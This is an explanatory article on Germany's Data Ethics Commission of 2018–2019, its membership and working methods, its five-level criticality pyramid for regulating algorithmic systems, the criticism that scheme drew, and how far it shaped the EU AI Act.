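# Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2018–2019) and its five-level scheme for regulating algorithms

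## Who sat on the Data Ethics Commission, and what was it asked to do?

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission, DEK) was a body of 16 experts that the German federal government set up in July 2018 to advise it on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. It is best known for a diagram in its final report, the opinion (Gutachten) of 23 October 2019. The diagram shows a pyramid of five levels, in which regulation gets stricter as a system's potential harm increases. It appeared eighteen months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

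Some journalists expected the opinion to influence regulation outside Germany. The day after its release, Meyer (2019) wrote in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold* that anyone curious about how AI would be regulated worldwide should look to Berlin. But the government had asked about much more than AI, and in much vaguer terms.

### Origin and mandate

Early in 2018, the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised a data ethics commission in their coalition agreement, in a passage reproduced on the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission* page. Within one year, the commission was to give government and parliament a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. The parties wrote that settling the ethical questions could speed up digital development and point to a way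 out of social conflicts over data.

In June 2018 the interior and justice ministries turned this into a list of guiding questions in three groups, covering algorithm-based prediction and decision-making, AI, and data. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist who sat on the commission, describes the list in *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020), an issue of the German computing journal FIfF-Kommunikation. The members were to develop ethical guidelines that would protect the individual, preserve social cohesion and secure prosperity. They were also to propose recommendations or "options for regulation" on how to put such guidelines into practice and supervise them. This second task invited them to write about law and enforcement as well as values.

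The government appointed the members on 18 July 2018. The interior and justice ministries ran a joint secretariat, but the members wrote the report on their own authority. Both ministers welcomed them at the first meeting in early September. According to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* (2018), the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, said that citizens expected their government to tell them how the technology could be used and where its limits lay. The justice minister, Katarina Barley, said that machines that assess people must be open to review and that their use must be transparent at all times.

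The commission was given one year but took just under fourteen months from its first meeting to the handover of its opinion. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner and a member from January 2019, thought this was far too little time for the questions it had been asked. In *Alle meine Daten*, a lecture he gave twelve days after the handover, Kelber (2019) estimated that the questions required five to ten years of work.

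In its key-points paper of July 2018, the German Federal Government (2018) promised to act on the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations as it developed and carried out a national AI strategy. The commission sent its first, short recommendation in October 2018, about a month after it started work. It asked the government to commit itself to ethical and legal principles throughout the development and use of AI, and to help people understand the technology and think critically about it. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) followed in November. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote the strategy. The commission was attached to the interior and justice ministries, so despite the July promise it had no obvious power over what the other ministries wrote.

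### The members

Two professors led the commission as "co-spokespersons", in practice co-chairs. Christiane Wendehorst was, and still is, professor of civil law at the University of Vienna. She was also president of the European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European legislation. Christiane Woopen was professor of medical ethics at the University of Cologne and chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. She had chaired the German Ethics Council, the country's standing advisory body on ethical questions, from 2012 to 2016. In 2021 she moved to the University of Bonn, where she directs the Center for Life Ethics.

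The Data Ethics Commission printed the full list of members, with their posts as of 10 October 2019, at the end of the opinion's executive summary. Sorted by background, it looks like this:

| Background | Members and their posts in October 2019 |
|---|---|
| Law | Christiane Wendehorst (University of Vienna, co-chair); Dirk Heckmann (Technical University of Munich, judge at the Bavarian Constitutional Court); Mario Martini (German University of Administrative Sciences Speyer); Rolf Schwartmann (Cologne University of Applied Sciences, chairman of the German Association for Data Protection and Data Security); Thomas Wischmeyer (University of Bielefeld) |
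| Ethics and theology | Christiane Woopen (University of Cologne, co-chair); Judith Simon (ethics in information technology, University of Hamburg); Johanna Haberer (Christian media studies, University of Erlangen-Nuremberg) |
| Computer and data science | Sabine Sachweh (Dortmund University of Applied Sciences and Arts); Wolfgang Wahlster (Saarland University, German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence); Christin Schäfer (founder of the data science company acs plus) |
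| Data protection authorities | Ulrich Kelber (Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information); Marit Hansen (Data Protection Commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein) |
| Industry | Dieter Kempf (president of the Federation of German Industries, BDI) |
| Consumers | Klaus Müller (executive director of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, vzbv) |
| European Commission | Paul Nemitz (principal adviser in the department for justice and consumers) |

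Nemitz's post made him a possible channel to Brussels, and Müller has since 2022 headed the Federal Network Agency, a national regulator.

Only one member changed during the term. Andrea Voßhoff was on the July 2018 list, but Kelber took her seat when he succeeded her as federal data protection commissioner in January 2019. Most members sat in a personal capacity, but three seats belonged to institutions: the federal data protection commissioner, the industry federation and the consumer federation. These three could send a substitute when needed.

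Hansen notes in FIfF-Kommunikation that only a few members had thorough training in ethics. Lawyers were the largest group, she writes, and people who work mainly with information technology made up a much smaller share. She thought the surplus of lawyers suited the assignment, which is fair, given how much of it concerned regulation. Data protection was also well represented, with the two public commissioners and Schwartmann, who chaired a professional association in the field. Simon joined the German Ethics Council in the same year, according to Universität Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon zum Mitglied der Datenethikkommission und des Deutschen Ethikrats* (2018), so Woopen was not the commission's only link to that older council.

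Business and consumers were thus each represented by an organisation. No trade union held a seat, although software that screens applicants or monitors staff is one of the more obvious concerns for such a body. Digital rights groups and organisations speaking for people who face discrimination had no seats either, nor did the large internet platforms, unless one counts the industry federation. Members could still raise these groups' concerns. Kelber recalled that the commission included "champions" of digitalisation in business and "protectors" of employees, but the protectors acted out of conviction and did not answer to an employees' organisation.

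### How they worked

The members met privately every month for at least two days, usually at one of the two ministries. They heard outside experts at some sessions and exchanged views with other bodies working on related questions, including the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI and the government's Digital Council. A few events were open to the public, including a conference in February 2019 on self-determination in the age of AI and a round table in May with experts and stakeholders from Germany and abroad. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission holds public round table* (2019) reports that a state secretary from the justice ministry said there that it was time to think about "drawing red lines". In July 2019 the members held a retreat of several days to debate draft recommendations.

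Vocabulary was a problem from the start. Hansen writes in FIfF-Kommunikation that lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists use the same words for different things and think with different models, so misunderstandings are inevitable. She argues that the members of such a group need time to get used to one another and cannot shorten that time at will, so the one-year deadline was a strain.

A second difficulty, which Hansen regards as typical of debates that start from ethical principles, was that the members quickly agreed on abstract statements but disagreed once they looked at details. Working through concrete scenarios, under themes they had chosen together, helped them find common ground, and the recommendations grew out of that. Kelber recalled that towards the end, sessions ran late into the evening. He remembered pleas for the freedom of medical research being met with pleas for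 the protection of patients' data, and a general willingness to compromise. The members received no fee for their work.

All members adopted the recommendations by consensus. The industry federation and the consumer federation therefore backed the same 75 points, which gave the opinion some political weight when it came out. The consensus also makes it hard to reconstruct who gave way on what. The meetings were closed, and the two fullest accounts come from Hansen and Kelber, both data protection commissioners who were pleased with the result. A member who had lost an argument, for example about business access to data, might have described the atmosphere less favorably.

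### The groundwork of the opinion

The Data Ethics Commission's 240-page opinion begins with seven principles, which the members drew from the values and rights in the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The commission held that digital technology has not changed the ethical framework and that these values and rights still apply, though new situations call for a new balance between them.

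- **Human dignity** means that every person has unconditional value. It rules out total digital surveillance of an individual, and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion.
- **Self-determination** includes a person's control over information about themselves, and more broadly the ability to act as a player in a data society rather than as its raw material.
- **Privacy** protects freedom and personal identity, for example against the wholesale collection of data on intimate matters.
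- **Security** covers physical and emotional safety, the resilience of systems against attack and misuse, and also the protection of the environment.
- **Democracy** can gain from new forms of participation and suffer from manipulation and radicalisation.
- **Justice and solidarity** require fair access and fair distribution where data and technology concentrate power.
- **Sustainability** asks that digital technology serve economic, ecological and social goals.

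Few people would object to any of these, which supports Hansen's point that it is easy to agree in the abstract. By 2019 companies, associations and governments had produced many voluntary ethics guidelines for software. Veronika Thiel searched for them for the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch and had found 109 by October 2019. Writing in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation as Hansen, she concluded that there was much talk and little practice. The Data Ethics Commission went beyond such guidelines and took the more contentious view that regulation is necessary and ethical principles cannot replace it, least of all where fundamental rights are at stake, because there the elected legislature has to make the central decisions.

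The members qualified this in a passage that seems to reflect the views of both federations. They wrote that not everything that matters ethically belongs in a statute, and that some statutes exist for purely pragmatic reasons. They also warned that overly detailed rules can stifle innovation and leave German companies behind their foreign competitors. They therefore wanted legislation to work alongside technical standards, state-supervised industry codes, and the design of the technology itself.

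The members also rearranged the government's questions. The ministries had listed AI as a separate topic, next to algorithmic decision-making. The opinion does define AI, and Clifford Chance's *Report by the German Data Ethics Commission on data handling* (2019) quotes the definition. It is roughly a general term for technologies that use complex machine processing of large and varied data sets to reach results comparable to those of human intelligence. But the members declined to base their rules on this definition because they saw AI as only one kind of algorithmic system, raising much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. Kelber explained in his lecture that public debate had fixed on AI and machine learning, while "classic" algorithms pose the same problems. For example, a person wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much if the decision came from a crude points formula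 as if it came from a system that learned from data.

The word "system" in the term is also broad. An algorithmic system computes results that feed into decisions, and the members used the word to mean the whole arrangement around the code: the training data, the underlying technical layers, the people involved and the procedures they follow. Hansen gives the example of a spam filter. Most people don't know how theirs works, but that is no reason to switch it off, because the filter moves suspect messages to a folder where the user can check for mistakes. This safeguard is part of the procedure, so someone who inspected only the algorithm would miss it.

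The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three kinds of decisions by how much a human still decides. In the loan example, the decision is *algorithm-based* if a bank employee considers a computed score along with other documents and then decides independently. It is *algorithm-driven* if the score shapes the outcome so heavily that the employee has little real room to depart from it. It is *algorithm-determined* if the refusal goes out automatically, with no human decision in the individual case. The middle category is especially useful because a law limited to full automation would not cover these decisions, since a person is still involved.

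The commission treated AI as part of the larger class of algorithmic systems, which left two perspectives, one on data and one on algorithms. The data perspective considers where data come from and how processing them affects the parties involved, such as the person the data describe or the owner of the device that recorded them. It deals largely with rights that one party can enforce against another, and much depends on whether the data are personal, because data protection law applies only to personal data. The algorithms perspective considers the system and its effects on individuals and society. The members insisted that the two discussions are complementary and that each has its own kind of legislation, so they divided their recommendations into 35 on data and 40 on algorithmic systems.

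The practical reason for keeping them apart is that a system trained only on non-personal data can still injure people or treat them unfairly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on processing personal data, does not cover such cases. The members wanted a separate EU regulation on algorithmic systems to cover them, and the pyramid was their proposal for how strict it should be.

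## How does the five-level criticality pyramid work, and what was said against it?

The pyramid applies the principle in recommendation 36 that the more harm a system could do, the stricter the requirements and the further the authorities may intervene. The Data Ethics Commission called a system's position on this scale its criticality. An assessor estimates the system's potential for harm and assigns it a level from 1 to 5, and the level determines which measures may be considered.

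### Estimating the potential for harm

Potential for harm combines two things, how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For severity, the Data Ethics Commission named five factors:

- the importance of the rights and interests at stake, such as life and physical integrity, privacy, or protection from discrimination
- how badly an individual could suffer, including non-material harm and losses that are hard to express in money
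- the number of people affected
- the total amount of harm
- the harm to society as a whole, which can go well beyond the sum of the individual harms

The last factor is the least obvious. Two computer scientists, Krafft and Zweig (2019), give an example in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the consumer federation vzbv. In a passenger survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra for their seats sat apart from their travel companions, compared with an average of 18%. This is an annoyance for each passenger, but the Royal Aeronautical Society found that in an evacuation separated families move towards one another, sometimes against the escape route, and can hold up everybody else.

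The likelihood of harm depends on the software's role in the decision, the decision's complexity, its effects, and whether they can be reversed. The members presumably counted reversibility under likelihood rather than severity because a mistake corrected in time need not cause harm. Both likelihood and severity can also depend on whether the state or a private company operates the system, and on how much market power the company has.

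The assessor has to apply these factors to the whole sociotechnical system, including any later evaluation and adjustment. Another case from Krafft and Zweig shows why. The Canadian start-up Winterlight Labs developed a test for early signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's. The company trained the software on native English speakers with a particular dialect, and the software learned to associate short pauses in their answers with the disease. It later wrongly flagged people who paused because they were less fluent in English. The results had looked good on the original data, so the fault only became apparent once other people took the test.

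The loan example showed three degrees of software involvement in a decision. The decision can be algorithm-based, algorithm-driven or, if no human decides, algorithm-determined. The degree of involvement is only one factor in a system's level on the pyramid. A drinks machine takes money and releases a bottle without any human decision, yet it is on the lowest level, while a score that a judge only consults could do far more damage.

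Under existing law, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In recommendation 52, the Data Ethics Commission proposed additional protection for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions, because in practice their influence can be almost as great as that of fully automated ones. In return, the commission was willing to replace the article's general prohibition with more flexible, risk-based rules.

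### The five levels

The table combines the measures in the opinion with examples from slides that commission member Marit Hansen showed to computer scientists a month after the handover (Hansen 2019, *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*).

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures, only the quality requirements that apply to any product | Monitored spam filter, drinks machine |
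| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory bodies, checks after launch | Dynamic pricing (inferred) |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use | Personalised pricing (inferred) |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, fuller publication and live access for supervisory bodies | Personalised pricing by a firm with market power (inferred) |
| 5 | Untenable | Partial or complete ban | Autonomous weapons |

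Much of the underlying text is permissive. The members wanted regulation "on an as-needs basis" at Level 2, and wrote that licensing "may be justified" at Level 3 and that live access "may" be necessary at Level 4. The middle levels therefore work much like lists of measures from which the legislator can choose.

Two firmer duties start at Level 2. Recommendation 45 would require operators to make clear whether, when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system. This labelling duty would apply at every level, even to otherwise harmless systems, if people might mistake a machine for a human in an ethically problematic way.

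The other duty, in recommendation 49, is to produce and publish a risk assessment. It would have to cover risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment, including risks from non-personal data. The Data Ethics Commission also wanted it to cover how the operator measures data quality and model accuracy, for example through separate error rates for subgroups. Such an assessment might well have exposed the problem with the Alzheimer's test.

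From Level 3, recommendation 54 adds licensing or preliminary checks by supervisory institutions. At Level 4, the operator might also have to publish the factors in the calculation, their relative weights, the data used and the decision-making model. The live interface would give the authority "always-on" oversight of the system. That could be useful for a system that keeps changing after approval, since regulators can learn little about its later behaviour from an inspection before launch.

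People would also be entitled to more information about systems at higher levels of criticality. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The commission wanted to extend this right to all profiling and later to algorithm-based decisions. Journalists and researchers would be able to obtain some information about systems that affect society even if they were not affected themselves, subject to safeguards for the operator.

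The members were stricter about the state's use of algorithms. They wanted the government to consider unconditional rights of access to information when public bodies use Level 4 systems. They would have allowed algorithmic systems in the courts only in marginal areas. A professor of media, algorithms and society at Paderborn University strongly agreed in Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), a collection of academics' first reactions. The professor argued that applying the law takes social and historical knowledge and a thorough grasp of the case, which an algorithm cannot supply.

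### One shop, three levels

Online pricing is an example of how a system can move up the pyramid. A shop's software might raise the price of umbrellas when it rains. With this kind of dynamic pricing, every customer sees the same price at the same moment, and anyone who finds it too high can wait or buy elsewhere. At Level 2, the shop would have to disclose that an algorithm sets the price and publish a risk assessment.

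Now suppose the software calculates a separate price for each visitor from data about that person. This affects privacy and can disadvantage certain groups. Customers will also struggle to notice it, because they see only their own price. At Level 3, an authority might have to approve the software before the shop could use it.

In the last case, the shop also dominates its market, so customers have few alternatives and the same practice reaches many more of them. At Level 4, the shop might have to publish the factors it uses to set prices and the weight of each factor, and give the supervisory authority live access.

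Hansen listed the three cases in this order as examples for Levels 2 to 4 but did not say which case belongs to which level. The level given for each case is inferred from the order, and the reasons follow from the opinion's list of factors.

The software could be the same in the second and third cases. A company could therefore move up a level simply by growing, so somebody would have to repeat the assessment from time to time. Judging the system in its surroundings makes the scheme more demanding to run than a one-off product test.

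### A regulation for every sector

The members wanted to put the scheme into a new EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (recommendation 43). It would set general rules for all sectors on which systems are allowed, how to design them, what operators must disclose, what rights affected people have and who supervises compliance. EU and national laws for individual sectors would add more detailed rules, also based on criticality.

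Recommendation 44 deals with the boundary between this regulation and the GDPR. The members thought the new rules might need to be more flexible than data protection law, and left the exact boundary to the drafting process.

A research director at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg told the Science Media Center that the graded oversight was innovative and important, but found it enormously complex to write rules for all sectors at once and feared that the regulation would remain very abstract. The proposed sectoral laws are meant to prevent this, though more legislators would then have to agree on what a level means. A professor of media law in Stuttgart pointed out that further research and the German states would have to work out the model's details for online media.

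### Where the idea came from

The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* notes that the five-level model attracted a lot of attention and describes it as based on a classical risk assessment. Ranking risks by likelihood and severity is much older than the debate about algorithms. Carmakers, for instance, sort safety-relevant electronics into four levels under an international standard, with stricter requirements at each step.

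The commission modelled its levels directly on the work of Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, according to *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel for a German expert network on AI. Krafft and Zweig had argued in January 2019 that monitoring every system would cost far more than it was worth and would hold back innovation. If a shopping site wrongly suggests boldly patterned outfits to a customer, she notices after a few bad suggestions and can go elsewhere, so the site does not need the controls that suit medicine or aviation safety.

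They therefore proposed five classes, numbered 0 to 4. A system's class depends on the possible damage to individuals and society, and on the chance of correcting a wrong judgement or getting a new one. Class 0 carries no technical requirements. Class 1 requires continuous testing of the system from outside, as a black box, and Class 2 also requires a check of its goals. Class 3 allows only systems whose workings people can follow, and Class 4 allows no systems at all.

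The two schemes are plainly similar, but the Data Ethics Commission changed more than the numbering. It used likelihood as its second dimension and reduced correctability to one factor among several. Zweig's group, the Algorithm Accountability Lab, required comprehensible systems in its second-highest zone and described this as a very strong restriction. It would exclude many machine-learning models altogether, whereas the pyramid might still allow them at Level 4, under close supervision and with extensive publication.

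Many of the instruments also appear in the work of Mario Martini, a public lawyer and member of the Data Ethics Commission. In *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), he rejected a single rule for all systems because he thought it would be too crude, though easy to apply. He proposed official checks before systems are used in sensitive fields, a published impact assessment, and an interface for tests and outside inspection. He discussed thresholds based on the number of people affected, the sensitivity of their fundamental rights, whether they had alternatives, and the type and extent of the damage.

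Martini finished this report in May 2019, while the members were still deliberating, so the commission could have drawn ideas from the report or the report from the commission. But he based the report's section on instruments on a 2017 article and a book, which suggests that he brought at least some of the ideas to the commission. Like Krafft and Zweig, he wrote for the consumer federation vzbv, which had thus paid for much of the preparatory thinking. Its executive director also sat on the Data Ethics Commission.

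### The drinks machine

The most vocal critic was Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. On the day of the handover, Bitkom (2019) welcomed a broad debate on data ethics but warned of a rage for regulation and said the proposals on algorithms went too far. It published its full argument in April 2020 in its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020).

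Bitkom accepted that risk depends on where and how people use an algorithm. It complained that the Data Ethics Commission had stated this idea but then treated the technology itself as generally risky. It pointed out that the commission had assigned a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. Bitkom wrote that regulation on this basis would create useless bureaucracy and could undermine the government's own strategy of promoting AI. It also said that examples of what AI can improve were missing from a debate it considered driven mostly by fear.

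The drinks machine is a bad example because it is on Level 1, where systems carry no special duties. Hansen showed a newspaper report of Bitkom's criticism in her talk and added only "Echt jetzt?" ("Seriously?"). Wendehorst, one of the commission's two co-chairs, also stressed years later that the pyramid has a large "green area" (*Datenethikkommission revisited*, 2024). The Federation of German Industries had approved the recommendations, so business was not united against them.

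Part of Bitkom's worry still holds, however. Firm duties begin at Level 2, where there is only "some" potential for harm, and the term "algorithmic system" covers much ordinary business software. The size of the green area depends on what counts as "negligible" potential for harm, which the members did not define. Even the operator of a harmless system would presumably need to check that it belongs on Level 1.

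The two sides also disagreed about trust. Bitkom held that finding potential for harm everywhere would not make people trust digital products. A year after the handover, vzbv (2020) replied that much of the distrust is justified, because outsiders cannot tell whether a system obeys the law or discriminates unfairly. It argued that trust and acceptance would grow if the proposals on transparency, quality and oversight became law. It also thought that business was putting strong pressure on the European Commission and the German government. vzbv was not neutral, having co-written the recommendations, but its argument does address Bitkom's, because people have more reason to trust a product that someone independent can inspect.

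### Would two assessors agree?

A more serious difficulty is that the Data Ethics Commission listed its scoring factors without weights, scales or thresholds. Recommendation 37 leaves it to the legislator to develop a uniform assessment scheme. Until one exists, two careful people can place the same system on different levels.

The airline seats show how two assessors can apply the factors correctly and still reach different levels because they know different things. An assessor who considers individual passengers will find irritation and perhaps a small extra cost, which suggests Level 1 or 2. Another who has read the evacuation study will choose a higher level.

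Dating apps raise a different problem, because assessors would disagree about values even if they had the same facts. A rival scheme described by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, rates the risk of the system separately from the risk of its use. It gives a dating app a high system risk but still puts it in the green zone, because users have no physical or financial harm to fear and joined voluntarily. The Data Ethics Commission's factors could easily put the same app at Level 2 or above, since it processes intimate data about many people and the factors include non-material harm but not whether use is voluntary.

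Several academics saw this problem within hours of the handover. A lecturer in information systems at Münster told the Science Media Center that the approach was valid, but asked who would set the levels and whether the process would be democratically legitimate. The lecturer also asked whether examiners should test the algorithm or the data when a system learns. The Paderborn professor thought it sensible to regulate by risk but doubted that five simple levels could capture so much complexity, and noted that the members themselves had added special requirements for courts and online media.

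Heesen and colleagues later also questioned how well the likelihood of harm can be estimated. Engineers can calculate the probability of a failure when they know a system's architecture and have experience with similar ones. With new AI systems, people often suspect harms before they have evidence of them, so an estimate may be little more than a guess. Heesen and colleagues still considered criticality a promising concept, but they preferred to assess each system in its context, since the same system can be harmless in one setting and highly critical in another.

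The members had some answers to the criticism. They called the five levels "a useful first stage". Hansen wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation that the opinion was never meant to contain draft laws and that others now had to make it concrete. Leaving the criteria to parliament fits the members' view that elected legislators should make the central decisions on fundamental rights. Wendehorst emphasised that the choice of level would follow a catalogue of criteria and that others could check it.

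These answers settle who should decide but do not make the results consistent. Others can check a placement only against a finished catalogue, and in 2019 nobody had written one. The law firm Clifford Chance, in its *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), welcomed many of the proposals and left the legislator the same task of turning them into workable legal requirements. A legislator could avoid much of the scoring by listing sensitive uses in the law. Companies could then tell more easily whether the law covers them, but a harmful use nobody had foreseen would not be covered until someone amended the list.

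## How far did the pyramid shape the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on a list. It bans certain practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which it identifies mainly by naming products and uses. It imposes lighter duties for some other systems and none for most software. Yet the European Commission illustrated the first draft, presented in April 2021, with a coloured pyramid that looked a lot like the German one.

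Officials in Brussels knew of the Data Ethics Commission's proposal, because the European Commission had mentioned it in print fourteen months before proposing the Act. The evidence that it determined any part of the Act is much weaker. The Act most resembles the pyramid in the general idea of regulating systems according to risk, which was also available elsewhere. It differs most on the stricter instruments that the pyramid attached to its upper levels.

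### The White Paper and the replies to it

Meyer's forecast in Fortune (2019) that Berlin would shape AI rules worldwide relied on the precedent of the GDPR, which drew on German data protection rules and then influenced other countries because of the EU's economic weight. The first sign that this might happen again came four months after the handover.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which opened the consultation on EU rules, describes the German scheme in one sentence, as a five-level system that runs from no regulation for the most innocuous AI to a complete ban on the most dangerous. The sentence comes after a remark that member states lacked a common European framework and before two other national projects, a Danish "Data Ethics Seal" and a voluntary certification scheme in Malta. The European Commission concluded that the single market might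 fragment if the EU did nothing. The German proposal was an odd example of this risk, since the Data Ethics Commission had itself asked for an EU regulation. The passage shows that the European Commission knew of the pyramid and used it as an argument for acting, but not that it wanted to copy it.

The White Paper's own scheme had only two categories, high-risk and everything else. An application would normally count as high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its particular use was likely to create significant risks. Software for scheduling hospital appointments would meet the first condition but normally not the second. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector. The new requirements would apply only to high-risk applications. All others would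 remain under existing law, with a voluntary label available.

Germany's federal government objected to this and replied that a classification with more than two levels would be appropriate. It doubted that existing law was enough for every application below "high" risk. It asked the European Commission to work with the member states on a scheme that would grade risks by the severity and likelihood of damage and leave harmless applications free of specific controls. The government also argued that if the sector test needed exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification, the Commission should reconsider the test. Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) reported the reply on 1 July, in the week Germany took over the presidency of the Council of the EU.

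The German government used the reasoning behind the pyramid and some of its vocabulary, including *Schädigungspotenzial*, the German term for potential for harm in the Data Ethics Commission's opinion. But it did not cite the opinion or ask for five levels, even though it had promised in 2018 to act on the commission's recommendations.

The governing parties in parliament were more open about the source. In a September motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), they called for a review of whether two risk classes were enough. The review was to consider the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission and of parliament's own inquiry commission on AI. The consumer federation vzbv (2020) also criticised the scheme as binary and asked for graduated levels. It wanted the law to cover harmful uses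 in any sector, such as insurance or online shopping.

Wendehorst, the Data Ethics Commission's co-chair, was less attached to the levels. In June 2020 she wrote the part on private companies in a joint submission, Schneider, Clément and colleagues' *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*. She rejected the sector test and wanted criteria like those in the opinion to determine which uses are high-risk. But she wrote that fixed risk levels were "not decisive" as long as the measures were proportionate to the risk. She suggested combining three things:

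- general principles for all AI
- a blacklist of practices such as total surveillance, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people
- a full set of rules for defined high-risk uses only, such as recruitment, credit scoring, the allocation of education places and personalised pricing

The last two items resemble the Act's structure more closely than the five levels do. If Wendehorst influenced that structure, she may have done so as much through this submission as through the opinion. But the submission was only one of more than 1,250 responses to the White Paper.

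### The proposal of April 2021

DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, commissioned a study to support its assessment of the planned law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) describes the five German levels in little more than a page, as part of a survey of seven countries. It notes that the German scheme applies to every sector and departs from the White Paper's split into high and low risk. DG CONNECT therefore had an accurate summary of the pyramid, though Renda and colleagues finished the manuscript only in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the law.

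The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) suggests that the proposal did not follow a German model, since none of the five policy options it considered was a graded scheme. The options were a voluntary label, separate rules for individual sectors, mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, the same requirements plus codes of conduct for other AI, and requirements for all AI regardless of risk. The Commission chose the fourth, which kept the White Paper's basic division. The proposal also contained bans and a few transparency duties, and with these additions it could be drawn as four tiers.

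In the drawing, red stood for unacceptable risk, orange for high risk, yellow for low risk and green for minimal or no risk. In *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), the AI-Regulation Chair, a research group in Grenoble, judged that the European Commission's rationale was "closely aligning" with the German proposal. The one difference it saw was that the EU pyramid's broad base also conveys that most AI needs little or no regulation, while the German pyramid shows only criticality. That probably understates the likeness, since Wendehorst has stressed that the German pyramid has a large green area too. However, the group inferred the connection from the resemblance and gave no evidence of how the drafters arrived at their diagram.

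Wendehorst made the strongest claim of influence in January 2024, when she said that the EU legislator had been guided by the Data Ethics Commission's theoretical concepts, including the criticality pyramid. She knows the material better than almost anyone, but she was assessing her own work.

Wendehorst was more guarded in an earlier comparison, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, written soon after the proposal appeared. She agreed that the proposal reflected many of the opinion's points, but warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not distract from "very important differences". Under the proposal, companies would mostly assess their own systems, and affected people would get no explanation and no individual rights. She also saw little concern for consumers or for effects on society. Her two statements are compatible if the EU adopted the concept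 but left out much of the content.

Paul Nemitz is the most obvious personal link, because he sat on the Data Ethics Commission while working in the European Commission's justice department. But DG CONNECT led the work on the AI Act. Nemitz could have talked to colleagues there, as could Woopen, who chaired an ethics group that advised the European Commission, but none of the documents shows that either of them brought the pyramid into the draft. The White Paper had already described the idea publicly, so the drafters did not need to hear about it from either of them.

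### Other possible sources

The European Commission's own account of the preparatory work starts in 2018 with its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group, best known for its ethics guidelines of April 2019, also published policy recommendations in June 2019, four months before the opinion. It called for several classes of risk, with a stronger regulatory response the greater the impact or probability of harm, and for a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. The group did not set out numbered levels with measures attached to each, but the European Commission had received the pyramid's basic principle before the Data Ethics Commission finished its work.

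Canada had a working scheme with levels even earlier. A government directive that took effect in November 2018 sorts automated decisions by federal bodies into four levels, from Level I, for small, brief and reversible effects, to Level IV, for very large and irreversible ones. From Level III, a human must make the final decision and a senior official must approve the system before launch. At Level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must give this approval. The directive covers only the federal government and has no level for bans, so it matches the EU pyramid less closely than the German scheme does. But Renda and colleagues gave it about five pages, several times as much space as they gave the German opinion.

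They also describe a Singaporean framework that plots the probability of harm against its severity, and note that several replies to the White Paper proposed something similar. Any of these could have led a drafter to a graded scheme.

The Act's regulatory mechanisms draw far more on EU product safety law than on the pyramid. Under that law, a manufacturer checks that a product meets essential requirements, sometimes with an outside body, and can then sell it throughout the EU. The AI Act applies the same procedure, called conformity assessment, to high-risk systems. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, also part of product safety law, already sorted devices into four risk classes. The GDPR already required companies to assess the impact of risky data processing in advance, and it was a precedent for a single EU law covering every sector.

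The German opinion is the most likely source of the AI Act's single scale, which runs from no regulation to a ban and covers public and private users in every sector. The High-Level Expert Group had already stated much of the principle, but the Data Ethics Commission turned it into a diagram that people could understand and copy. The people who designed the Act at the European Commission plausibly had that diagram in mind. Showing that it was decisive would require a draft, a memo or the recollection of someone who worked on the text.

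### The two schemes compared

The table sets the opinion against the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| | Opinion (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All algorithmic systems, including simple formulas | AI systems that infer how to produce their outputs, plus general-purpose AI models |
| Levels | Five | Four in the European Commission's diagram, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
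| Assigning a level | Assessment of each system against criteria | Mainly fixed lists of products and uses, with some exemptions |
| Check before use | Approval by an authority may be required from Level 3 | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
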